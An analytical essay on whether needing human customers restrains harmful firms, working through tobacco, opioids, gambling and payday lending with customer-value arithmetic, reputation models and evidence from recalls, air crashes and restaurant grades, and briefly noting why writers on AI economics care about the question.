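# Does needing human customers restrain harmful firms?

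## The claim, and why these four industries test it

People have long thought that a firm that sells to the public has a reason not to hurt people, because those it hurts may stop buying. Customer dependence is a firm's need for revenue from human buyers. Restraint means that a firm harms people less than it otherwise would, because harming them would cost it money. The claim is that customer dependence produces restraint.

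Cigarettes, prescription opioids, gambling and payday lending are difficult cases for this claim because firms in all four industries needed human customers and still did them a great deal of harm.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim's most famous precursor is a passage in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), by the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith, which Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* reprints. Smith observed that people get their dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker look after their own interest, not because they are kind. This explains why tradesmen supply their customers, but it leaves open whether what they sell, including the brewer's beer, is good for anyone.

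Smith came closer to this claim later in the same book, in *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, where he attacked the idea that guilds keep up the quality of work. He wrote that the real discipline over a workman comes from his customers, and that fear of losing their business "restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence". But a guild with an exclusive right to a trade weakens this discipline, because townspeople must hire its members whether they behave well or badly. Anyone who wanted decent work had to order it in the suburbs, where workmen had only their character to depend on, and then smuggle it into town.

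Smith added two more conditions in his lectures. In the part called *Of Police*, he argued that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day cannot gain as much by cheating as he would lose by merely appearing to cheat. He thought people who seldom deal with one another are readier to cheat, and gave the example of ambassadors, whose nations negotiate two or three times a century and may gain more from one fraud than they lose through a bad name. In the same lectures, he conceded that a buyer cannot inspect a large piece of cloth and has to trust the stampmaster, an inspector who vouched for it. In Smith's version, which is much narrower than the slogan, fear of losing customers keeps a seller honest if customers can go elsewhere, if they deal with the seller often, and if they or somebody they trust can spot the cheat. Smokers buy cigarettes far more often than most people hire a builder,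 so frequent dealing cannot be enough by itself.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two things a dissatisfied customer can do: stop buying, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Voice includes writing to the manager, appealing to a higher authority, and protesting to stir up public opinion. Customer dependence works mainly through exit, since a firm loses revenue only when somebody buys less. Voice can work too, but managers can ignore a complaint unless they fear that customers will leave or that a court or government will act. Some forms of voice are also open to people who aren't customers, as when someone who has never smoked votes for a cigarette tax.

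Writers on AI have taken up the claim because they expect firms to need human customers less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's labour and spending, and that people would gradually lose influence as AI replaced them. Drago and Laine make the same point about consumers in *The Intelligence Curse*: "Humans might need to serve the market, but the market serves them back." In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) traces human leverage over AI to the AI's dependence on what people supply and to the losses people can impose on it. Leverage here means people's ability to change what an AI does by making its choices more or less advantageous to it.

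None of these writers' arguments requires that needing customers fully restrains firms today. Kulveit and colleagues say that markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions and that some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an early sketch of automated firms that trade only with each other, lists things corporations do for profit today, including environmental devastation and funding biased science. But the amount of restraint matters to the argument. If needing customers holds firms back only a little, people have less to lose when firms stop needing them, and less reason to expect that keeping AI firms selling to humans will make them safe.

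### Four strengths of the claim

"A firm has a reason not to hurt its customers" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not refute another.

A firm that depends on its customers may try to keep them alive, because dead customers buy nothing. The strength of this incentive depends on how much profit the firm still expects from a customer, and therefore on when the customer would die.

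Needing customers may give a firm some interest in keeping them solvent, since a firm that wants to be paid next year needs customers who still have money then. But the firm only needs a customer who can make the next payment, and that customer may have no savings and be falling behind on the rent. If the customer is likely to leave soon anyway, or to spend the money with a rival, the firm may do better to take what it can now.

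Needing customers may keep firms from deceiving them, which is the version of the claim Smith argued for. This depends on how soon customers discover the lie. The firm loses their business if they find out within a week, but the managers who lied may lose nothing if it takes thirty years.

Or dependence on customers may keep firms from harming them at all. Hardly anyone would defend this claim explicitly, but people easily assume it when they say that markets give people what they want. It includes the other three claims, which do not include each other. A lender can state every charge truthfully and still ruin the borrower, and a cigarette company's product can destroy a smoker's lungs without ruining the smoker's finances.

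All four versions need a standard for harm, and Mohseni's paper provides a useful one by separating two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is how well off someone would be without the other party. The disagreement point is how well off they would be if dealings broke down now. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which can be worse than never having met the other side. Mohseni is writing about humans and AI, but the distinction fits addiction closely. Someone who has never smoked can go without cigarettes without difficulty, while someone who has smoked for twenty years has to endure withdrawal. Each new pack may therefore be better for the smoker than no pack, even though the smoker may be far worse off than if they had never started. Here, a firm harms customers if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, so repeat purchases do not prove that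 a customer has gained.

### The four industries

Companies such as Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds sell cigarettes, whose smoke delivers nicotine, an addictive drug. The smoke also causes lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, usually after decades of smoking.

Prescription opioids are painkillers related to morphine. They can cause addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. In 1996 the American company Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. It became the best-known brand in the US opioid crisis.

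Gambling firms run casinos, slot machines, betting shops and websites where the odds favour the firm. Their revenue is the money their customers lose, and some customers cannot control how much they bet.

A payday loan is a small loan, commonly of $500 or less, which the borrower usually repays in one payment on the next payday, two to four weeks later, according to *What is a payday loan?* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The CFPB's *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?* gives $15 per $100 as a common fee, so a borrower repays $345 on a $300 loan. For a two-week loan, that is an annual rate of almost 400 per cent. A borrower who cannot repay may be able to "roll over" the loan by paying the fee due plus a new fee for a few more weeks, but will still owe the original sum, as the Federal Trade Commission warns in *Payday Loans and Cash Advances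 Explained* (2024).

*Economic Model of Addiction*, a consultation draft from SocietyInside, groups cigarettes, gambling and opioids with other products that it calls "deliberately designed to undermine an individual's ability to control their usage". This strong claim about intent needs evidence for each firm. Payday lending, the fourth industry, is not on the list, which helps the comparison. If needing customers failed to restrain firms in all four industries, addiction alone cannot be the explanation.

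### What harmful industries can and cannot show

Many notorious corporate harms are poor tests of the claim because they fall on third parties, people who are not the firm's customers, workers or investors. A chemical plant that poisons a river may never have sold anything to the families downstream, and it loses no sales when they fall ill. In the four industries, much of the harm fell on the people who used the product, and the firms wanted them to keep buying. Opioids are a partial exception, since doctors chose the drug and insurers often paid for it. A firm's dependence on its customers should protect these users if it protects anyone.

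These four industries can show that depending on customers is not enough to prevent serious harm, though one well-documented industry would be enough for that. They cannot show how much this dependence restrains the average firm, because they were chosen for having done harm. A researcher who studied only people injured in car crashes could prove that seat belts do not prevent every injury, but would not learn how many injuries they do prevent. Similarly, these four industries would look the same whether dependence on customers had restrained nearly every other industry or almost none.

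To judge whether needing customers restrained a firm, we would also have to know what it would have done without that need, and nobody has observed a Philip Morris that did not need smokers. A firm with no need of smokers' money would have had no reason to sell cigarettes, so in this industry the need for customers supplied the motive for the harm as well as whatever restraint there was. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI together with institutions, calls addictive products "human-antagonistic" economic activity and zero-sum financial speculation "human-detached". Writers who worry about AI firms trading among themselves are worried mostly about detachment, while the four industries are cases of antagonism. A detached firm has no reason to get people addicted, but it also has no commercial reason to avoid poisoning them. The history of tobacco cannot show which kind of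 firm would do people more harm.

Comparisons within an industry can partly test the claim. They can show whether firms treated customers better where customers could leave easily, or whether a firm changed its product after the danger became public and sales fell. Firms facing more competition can also be compared with firms facing less. In *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein argue from economic theory that more choice among digital platforms makes it more likely that some firms will compete on safety. If that holds for addictive products in general, rival cigarette makers or casinos should have tried to win customers by harming them less. However, none of these comparisons is an experiment. Laws, taxes and public knowledge tend to change at about the same time as sales, so the effect of losing customers is hard to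 isolate.

The best evidence for the claim would be a firm that learned of a danger and gave up profit to reduce it, before any court or regulator forced the change, because its managers expected to lose customers otherwise. A strong counterexample would be a firm whose managers knew of the danger but whose customers kept buying, and whose profits held up until someone other than the customers intervened. The exact evidence needed depends on how strong a version of the claim is being tested.

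| Dependence keeps customers... | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| alive | Firms give up sales to keep regular buyers from dying | Firms go on selling a product they know to be deadly, and prosper |
| solvent | Firms limit what a customer can lose or borrow before any law requires it | Firms earn much of their money from customers in financial trouble, and look for more of them |
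| undeceived | Firms disclose a danger before outsiders find it | Firms deny a danger that their own staff have found |
| unharmed | Firms change or drop products that leave buyers worse off | Buyers end up worse off than without the firm, and the firm prospers |

It is hard to establish why a firm made a product safer. A company that adds a warning label may fear losing sales or being sued, and only the first fear comes from depending on customers. Internal memos and court records are therefore better evidence than sales figures alone, because they can show what managers knew and which loss they were trying to avoid. If managers did not know that a product was dangerous, their failure to make it safer is weak evidence of whether the fear of losing customers would have moved them, unless they avoided finding out.

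## What a firm loses when it harms a customer

Managers who know that a product is dangerous have a commercial reason to make it safer only if the danger will drive away customers who are worth more to the firm than the profit from the harm. Simple arithmetic shows that those customers are often worth less than that profit, even when the product kills people.

### Five steps from harm to lost revenue

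For the fear of losing customers to restrain a firm fully, five things have to be true.

1. The customer notices the harm in time. Someone who gets lung cancer at 65 has already bought most of the cigarettes they will ever buy.
2. The customer can leave. Addiction or debt can keep people buying long after they have noticed.
3. The customer is the one who chooses and pays. A patient has little money to withdraw if a doctor picked the drug and an insurer bought it.
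4. The customer brings in less money once harmed. If a loan leaves someone so short of cash that they borrow again, the lender earns more from them.
5. The customer can find a rival that harms less. If every brand is equally deadly, a smoker who switches takes money from one firm and gives it to another that behaves no better.

A firm can sometimes lose money even when one of these steps fails. A customer's death costs the firm money whether or not anybody finds out what caused it, and a smoker who quits doesn't need a safer brand to switch to. But most of the restraint depends on customers deciding to stop buying or to switch, so if a step fails, the firm may have little reason to change.

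### What one customer is worth

A firm that drives away or kills a customer loses the profit that customer would still have brought in, which marketing researchers call customer lifetime value. *Valuing Customers* (Gupta, Lehmann and Stuart, 2004) calculates it by adding up the profit a firm expects from a customer in each future year. It gives less weight to later profits, partly because money now is worth more than money later and partly because the customer may have left by then.

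Gupta and colleagues use a single retention rate, which is the share of customers who stay from one year to the next. For deadly products it helps to separate the customers who quit from the customers who die. Let m be the yearly profit from a customer, r the firm's discount rate, q the yearly chance that the customer quits, and h the yearly chance that the customer dies. If these stay constant, the chance that the customer is still buying after t years is e^(−(q + h)t), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Adding up the profit over all future years gives the customer's value, V:

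V = ∫ m e^(−(r + q + h)t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity = m / (r + q + h)

If nobody ever quit or died, V would be m / r, which is the result Saylor Academy's *Customer Lifetime Value* gives for a customer who never leaves. Quitting and dying enter the formula in the same way, so a firm that cares only about V is indifferent between a customer who gives up smoking and one who dies of it.

Suppose that r is 0.08, q is 0.10 and h is 0.01. Then V is m / 0.19, or about 5.3 years' profit. Now suppose the firm makes its product more addictive and deadlier, so that the yearly chance of quitting halves to 0.05 and the yearly chance of dying doubles to 0.02. V rises to m / 0.15, or about 6.7 years' profit. The firm gains about 27 per cent on each customer, although twice as many die each year. The yearly chance of dying would have to rise sixfold, to 0.06, to cancel out the gain from lower quitting.

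If the product's death rate doubled without the product becoming more addictive, V would fall to m / 0.20, a loss of 5 per cent. So the firm has some interest in keeping its customers alive, and would pay up to 5 per cent of a customer's value to avoid the doubling.

Real firms can also gain a lot by keeping more of their customers. Gupta and colleagues applied their method to the credit card company Capital One and four internet firms, including Amazon and eBay. They found that improving retention by 1 per cent raised the value of a firm's customers by 3 to 7 per cent, while improving profit margins by 1 per cent raised it by only about 1 per cent. A firm can improve retention by serving customers better or by making it harder for them to leave, and the gain is the same either way.

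Subscriptions show how much the second method can be worth. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied records from a large payment card network. They found that cancellations jump in the months when people's cards are replaced and they have to actively renew their subscriptions. They estimate that inattention and the hassle of cancelling roughly double what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers. In the earlier working paper (2023), they found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. Strulov-Shlain concluded in a commentary on the research that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers. A drug that causes withdrawal symptoms is presumably even harder to give up than a forgotten streaming service.

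### A death fifty years away

The formula treats the chance of dying as constant, but smoking usually kills people after decades. To see how much the delay matters, take a customer who starts buying at 18, brings in $500 a year, never quits, and dies at 70 instead of 80. (The $500 is only an illustration, and not an estimate of what cigarette companies earn from a smoker.)

The firm loses ten yearly payments, or $5,000. But it would have received them between 53 and 62 years after the customer's first purchase. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, their value at the start is

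(500 / 0.08) × (1 / 1.08^52 − 1 / 1.08^62) ≈ $61

A customer who lived to 80 would be worth about $6,200 at the start, so the early death costs the firm about 1 per cent of the customer's value. A more patient firm, with a discount rate of 3 per cent, would value the lost decade at about $917 out of $14,000, or roughly 6.5 per cent.

These figures overstate a firm's incentive to keep its customers alive, because they are calculated as if nobody quits. If one customer in ten quit every year, fewer than one in 200 of those who started at 18 would still be buying at 70. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the lost decade would then be worth about 16 cents to the firm when the customer was 18.

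A firm with customers of all ages has more at stake than this. For a customer who is already 65 and won't quit, the years from 70 to 80 make up more than half of the remaining value to the firm, even at a discount rate of 8 per cent. So a cigarette company has an interest in keeping its older customers alive. But a safer cigarette would help a customer much less at 65 than it would have at 18, when the firm had almost nothing to gain from providing one.

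The customer loses ten years of life. Both calculations depend only on what the customer would have spent during those years, not on how much the years are worth to the customer.

### Replacing the customers who leave

A firm can grow while its customers are dying, as long as it recruits enough new ones. Gupta and colleagues calculate the total value of a firm's customers by adding up the value of each current and future customer and subtracting recruitment costs.

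Losing a customer often costs a firm more than the price of finding another. If the new customer would have come anyway, the firm has still lost all the profit from the old one. And if a firm already recruits everyone it can recruit profitably, attracting one more customer costs about as much as that customer is worth.

A firm that can serve only a limited number of people loses less from losing a customer if it can replace them. If a casino's slot machines are all in use and a gambler goes bankrupt, somebody else can take the seat. Suppose each gambler is worth $2,600 to the casino and attracting a new one costs $200. The bankruptcy then costs the casino about $200, plus whatever it would have earned while the seat was empty.

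New customers also matter because they have not experienced the harm done to earlier customers. If nobody tells them about it, the firm can harm them in the same way.

### When repeat sales keep a seller honest

The calculations so far count only the revenue from the person the firm harms. If other customers hear about the harm, they may leave too, and the firm could lose far more. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is strong enough to keep a seller honest without help from the courts.

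In their model, a seller promises high quality, and buyers cannot check the quality until after they have paid. A seller who cheats by supplying something cheaper makes extra profit for one period. By the next period every buyer knows, and nobody trusts that seller again. Let C be the profit from one period of cheating, H the profit from one period of honesty, and r the interest rate per period. Honesty pays if the value of being honest for ever is greater than the value of cheating once:

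H / r > C / (1 + r), which is the same as C / H < (1 + r) / r

If competition pushes the price down until it only covers the seller's costs, H is zero, and the seller always does better by cheating. Even perfect communication among buyers would not prevent this, because a firm that makes no profit from its future customers loses nothing when they leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers have to pay more than the cost of a good product, and they compare this extra payment to "protection money". Firms may then spend the extra on advertising or on equipment that they could not resell, and they lose the value of this investment if their reputation collapses. So needing revenue from customers may not restrain a firm at all unless it also makes a profit from them that it could not make elsewhere.

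Klein and Leffler's result assumes that every buyer discovers cheating by the next purchase, so it isn't necessarily good news about cigarettes, even though people buy them often and the brands are famous and heavily advertised. Suppose the discount rate is 8 per cent a year. If everyone finds out after one year, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 13.5 times the honest profit for that year. If it takes thirty years for everyone to find out, the relevant interest rate is the one for the whole thirty years, about 906 per cent. Cheating then pays if it raises profits during those years by just over 11 per cent, even if every customer then leaves for good.

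Klein and Leffler acknowledge other weaknesses in their argument. A firm gains more from cheating when new, uninformed customers keep arriving or old customers forget. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no price is high enough to keep it honest, because in the last period it has no future sales to protect. They also accept that government quality standards may be a cheaper solution when cheating is very profitable and contracts are expensive to write and enforce. Economists study how much reputation is worth to real firms by measuring how far a company's market value falls after a scandal, beyond its fines and legal costs.

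The theory also covers only broken promises. A company that openly sells something harmful to people who know it is harmful has not cheated anyone in Klein and Leffler's sense.

### Whether addicts plan ahead

The best-known economic theory of addiction is about buyers who know about the harm. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan.

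In their model, past consumption leaves a stock of effects in the body and mind, S, which gradually wears off. If c is current consumption and δ is the rate at which the effects wear off, then in the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

For a harmful drug, a larger stock leaves the person worse off and may reduce their earnings, but it also makes them want the next dose more. A smoker who plans ahead considers both effects. The full price of a cigarette is its shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do later. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more today leads them to consume more in the future. This happens when a larger stock raises their desire for the drug by more than it raises the full price.

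Strong addictions also have a tipping point, a stock above which consumption grows over time and below which it falls to zero. A stressful period, such as fighting in a war, can push someone past it and leave them addicted after the stress ends.

If smokers do weigh future illness when deciding whether to buy cigarettes, then a company that made a less deadly cigarette could sell more of them or charge more. That would give the company a reason to reduce the harm decades before anyone died. This is probably the strongest argument that needing customers restrains companies that sell addictive products.

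Some evidence supports this foresight. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that people's response to the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964, had lowered cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent eleven years later. They add that smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although any illness was probably decades away for them. But this evidence also shows how much the theory depends on information. Smokers could not take into account a danger they had not heard about, and much of the news came from a government report.

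The theory's most distinctive prediction is that smokers will cut down before a price rise, as soon as they learn it is coming. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* tested this using cigarette taxes that US states had passed but not yet started to collect. It showed that the earlier evidence for the prediction was very fragile, but its own monthly data strongly supported it. So smokers look ahead to some extent. That doesn't prove that they plan well, because someone who sincerely intends to quit next year but keeps putting it off might also respond to news of a tax.

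Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and better educated people. This is a serious problem for restraint if people start smoking young, since those deciding whether to start may give the least weight to the harm.

Becker and Murphy's conclusion depends on people knowing about the harm and keeping the same preferences over time. It also depends on a weak idea of rationality, as they acknowledge, under which people can discount the future so heavily that later harm barely affects their choices. A firm has no reason to protect such customers from illness in old age.

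Becker and Murphy also reply to the objection that addicts are often miserable. They say many people become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be "even more unhappy" if someone stopped them from consuming the drug. This may well be true, but they are comparing addicts who keep consuming the drug with addicts in withdrawal, not with people who never started.

### Why competitors may leave the harm in place

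Two economic models show why a competitor may not win over a firm's customers by telling them about harm they haven't noticed, even if telling them costs nothing.

The first is about hidden charges. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson imagine a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to supply. They assume that guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, and that these extras cost the hotel nothing. If guests ignore the extras when they book, competition drives the room's advertised price down to $80.

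Now a rival called Transparent offers rooms for $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. Guests who understand the warning keep booking the $80 room at Hilton and avoid the extras by, for example, bringing their own phones. If they value that trouble at $10, the room effectively costs them $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100. Transparent has educated Hilton's guests and gained no business, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

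Gabaix and Laibson's result holds only if the share of customers who overlook the extra charge is greater than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the highest charge the firm can impose. In the hotel example this is 10 / 20, so more than half of the guests must overlook the charge. The result also requires that customers who know about the charge can avoid it cheaply and still get the low advertised price. Gabaix and Laibson accept that people learn from experience, but they expect hidden charges to persist because inexperienced customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new charges.

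Illness from smoking does not fit this model well, because smokers cannot buy cigarettes and avoid the smoke. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies hidden costs that a product's buyers cannot avoid. It also assumes a limit on how far firms can lower the advertised price, which keeps competition from returning all the hidden profit to customers.

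Let v be the value of the product to a customer, u the value of the customer's best alternative, c the cost of making the product, f the lowest advertised price the firm can set, a the hidden charge, and s the firm's share of the market. A firm has no reason to reveal the hidden charges if

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

The left side is what the firm earns per potential customer by keeping quiet, and the right side is the most it could earn by telling everyone the truth and winning the whole market.

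Suppose ten firms share a market equally. The product costs $10 to make, its advertised price is $8, and a hidden charge adds $12. Each firm makes $10 on every sale, or $1 per potential customer. If the product is worth $15 more to customers than their best alternative, an honest firm could charge nearly $15, win the whole market, and make about $5 per potential customer. Some firm will therefore reveal the hidden charge. But if the product is worth only $9 more than the alternative, an honest firm could charge no more than $9 and would lose money on every sale. Every firm therefore keeps quiet, and customers keep paying $20.

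The most important assumption is that the product is worth less to people than it costs to make. Competition protects customers from deception about good products but not about such products, even when more firms enter the market. Heidhues and colleagues also show that a better alternative can make the deception safer for firms. Customers who understand the charges buy the better product, and a firm that educated the remaining customers would only lead them to buy it too.

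Cigarettes are still an imperfect match, since tobacco companies do not collect their customers' medical bills, but the same reasoning applies. If a cigarette company convinced smokers that all cigarettes were deadly, many of them might quit, and the company would gain little from its honesty. But a company that could make a much safer cigarette could sell it to the smokers it had frightened.

The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made a broader argument in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). By phishing they mean getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not the people themselves. As Akerlof explained in an interview with Tong (2015), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, the central idea is that in equilibrium somebody will take any available profit. Human weaknesses are one source of such profits. An extract from the book published by Outlook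 Business gives the example of the supermarket checkout, where shops put sweets and used to put cigarettes.

If Akerlof and Shiller are right, one firm's restraint may not protect anybody. A shop that removes cigarettes from its checkout may only send its customers to the shop next door. But the principle that someone will take any available profit also implies that someone should sell a safer product if people would pay more for it. To reach their pessimistic conclusion, Akerlof and Shiller also have to assume that exploiting people's weaknesses is often more profitable than giving them what they would want on reflection.

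*Phishing for Phools* opens with Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where the smell attracts passers-by. Kling replies in *Phools and Their Money* that most people walk past without buying anything, and that nobody mistakes a cinnamon roll for health food. He also argues that in many markets competition, cultural norms and regulation mostly allow decent firms to survive, and objects that the book gives no criteria for predicting which markets will be exploitative.

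This is a fair criticism of the book, but the more formal models supply some criteria. Exploitation should last longest where people discover the harm late, where new customers who don't know about it keep arriving, and where an honest competitor would persuade people to give up the product rather than switch sellers.

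## When customers' departures have punished firms

Customers sometimes punish firms heavily for harming them. The best evidence comes from product recalls, air crashes, dirty restaurants and financial misconduct, where economists could track sales or share prices just after the public learned of the harm.

### Separating lost reputation from the fine

A firm's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make, so a sudden fall after a scandal roughly measures the profit they now expect it to lose. Economists measure this fall with an event study. They estimate how the shares would have moved that day without the news, usually from how they moved in earlier months. The difference between the actual and expected movement is the abnormal return. Multiplying it by the firm's market value gives the loss in money. Subtracting the fine and other legal costs leaves the reputational penalty.

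Suppose a regulator fines a bank £5 million, and the bank is worth £2 billion. The bank's shares would normally have risen by 1 per cent that day, in line with the market, but they fall by 1.5 per cent. The abnormal return is −2.5 per cent, a loss of £50 million. The fine accounts for £5 million of this, and the reputational penalty is the other £45 million.

Firms that have published false accounts lose money in a third way when the truth comes out, because their overpriced shares fall to a more accurate price. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* separates this fall from the other losses and attributes about two thirds of the total loss to lost reputation, which is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. It defines lost reputation as the profit a firm loses when investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with it. A reputational penalty can therefore be large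 even if few customers leave.

Event studies can also miss part of the loss. If investors already thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a recall, the share price had already fallen by a tenth of the recall's cost, and the announcement lowers it by only the other nine tenths. A more serious problem is that these studies cover only the harms that came to light. If a firm hides a danger for thirty years, there is no announcement to study during that time.

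### Car recalls and the Ford Pinto

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, made the best-known case that investors punish dangerous products. They concluded that shareholders lost enough after car recalls to deter carmakers from selling hazardous cars. Researchers in several other recall studies found that shareholders lost more than the recall itself cost, and suggested that the rest was lost goodwill. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined Jarrell and Peltzman's work and found no statistically significant fall in share prices.

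Bromiley and Marcus (1989) raised further doubts in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, a study of 91 major recalls by the four big American carmakers. They left out any recall that the *Wall Street Journal* had hinted at in advance. The carmakers' shares fell by an abnormal 0.64 per cent over the day before the announcement and the day itself. About a week later they rose by an abnormal 1.11 per cent, which more than cancelled the loss, although Bromiley and Marcus accept that this rebound may be due to chance.

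The fall in share prices was statistically significant in only one of the periods studied, 1977–78, when the US road safety regulator was enforcing recalls so vigorously that carmakers recalled more cars than they built. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the regulator as much as to customers. Shares rose after about 40 per cent of recalls, so a manager who looked at recalls one at a time would have had trouble seeing any punishment.

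Bromiley and Marcus also calculated whether a company would profit from selling 1.5 million defective cars, using figures from the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank. A government investigation in 1978 linked the defect to 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. Repairing the tank before sale would have cost $11 to $23 a car. The company would have gained $28.9 million to $54.6 million in 1981 dollars by leaving the tank alone and launching the car early. After paying $23.6 million to $33.6 million to victims and lawyers, it would have been $5.3 million to $21 million better off.

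A recall would have cost between $33.8 million and $150.8 million, which is more than this gain. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how customers would respond. The low estimate of their effect is $1 million in lost profit, assuming that sales fall by 5 per cent for a month. The high estimate is $98 million, because Ford sold 33,000 fewer Pintos in the year after the recall and paid dealers a bonus on each one they did sell. Losing customers may therefore have been the largest cost of the recall, but those customers left after it. Selling the defective car is profitable if the gain is greater than the cost of a recall multiplied by its expected probability. With the highest gain and the lowest cost, this is true up to a probability of 62 per cent, but with the lowest gain and the highest cost, it is true only up to about 3.5 per cent.

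Share prices seem to respond to how dangerous a product is. *Meat and Poultry Recalls*, in the trade magazine Pork Business, reports research in which meat companies' share returns fell by 0.63 per cent on average within five days of a recall, and by 1.15 per cent if the meat was a health hazard. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* estimates from recalls and share prices that reputation makes up 8.3 per cent of a firm's value. This gives firms a reason to be careful, but in the model a firm's value recovers steadily after each recall, and markets achieve only 26 per cent of the best possible welfare.

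### The toy recalls of 2007

*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007. About half of the toy recalls were for lead, which can damage a child's brain. Freedman and colleagues had sales data, so they could see what customers did, not only what investors expected them to do.

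A 2009 working paper compared sales of infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 with those in earlier years. Manufacturers sold about 30 per cent less of the types of toy they had recalled, relative to their other toys. Mattel sold 53 per cent fewer Dora the Explorer figures and playsets, some of which it had recalled for lead paint.

But manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25 per cent fewer toys than in 2005. Mattel had twelve recalls, and its Christmas sales fell by 18 per cent, while the whole market fell by 25 per cent and some firms with no recalls lost even more. A large firm can therefore lose a smaller share of its sales after its own careless mistakes than a small rival that was careful. Freedman and colleagues suggest that parents may have switched from the recalled types of toy to other types that Mattel also made, or may not have known which company made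 which brand.

The punishment also depended on outsiders testing the toys and publicising the results, because parents cannot see lead in paint and its effects, unlike choking, appear later. Freedman and colleagues found no effect on sales when fewer than ten news articles mentioned a recall in the month after it, but sales of that type of toy fell substantially when more than 100 did.

The toy recalls also show how much an event study can miss. Sales fell heavily, but the average abnormal return over the two days from each 2007 announcement was −0.09 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between late May and the end of December, however, shares fell by 25.6 per cent at toymakers with recalls and by 7.6 per cent at those without. Freedman and colleagues concluded that investors had gradually lowered their valuations of the whole industry, but could not tell whether investors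 feared that toymakers would lose customers or expected stricter regulation. Congress did pass a new product safety law in 2008.

### Air crashes

A plane crash seems an even better test of whether customers punish harm, since the news spreads quickly and people know which airline was flying. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, found that investors marked down an airline's shares after crashes that were its fault but not after other crashes. This is what we would expect if passengers and insurers judge airlines by how carefully they fly, and not just by their luck.

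It is less clear that passengers leave after a crash. In a review of earlier research, Freedman and colleagues mention a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, which found that a crash had little or no effect on demand. If demand barely changes, much of the fall in share prices may come from other costs, such as insurance. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. They concluded that these losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

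### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants are a clearer test because what customers could learn about them changed suddenly. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County had been scoring kitchens for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, though some cities in the county adopted it later.

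Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than they would have with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5 per cent.

Higher scores might only mean that inspectors were grading more generously, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. They found that the grades cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 per cent, and this finding became one of the most cited in research on consumer information.

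Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced foodborne illness has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Cases then dropped sharply. Jin and Leslie's method produced almost the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, where restaurant grading had not changed. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores.

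In a 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. But they accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have affected neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019), Handan-Nader and Ho questioned whether grading in one county could have cut illness across the region by a fifth so quickly. An outbreak that was already ending seems a more likely explanation.

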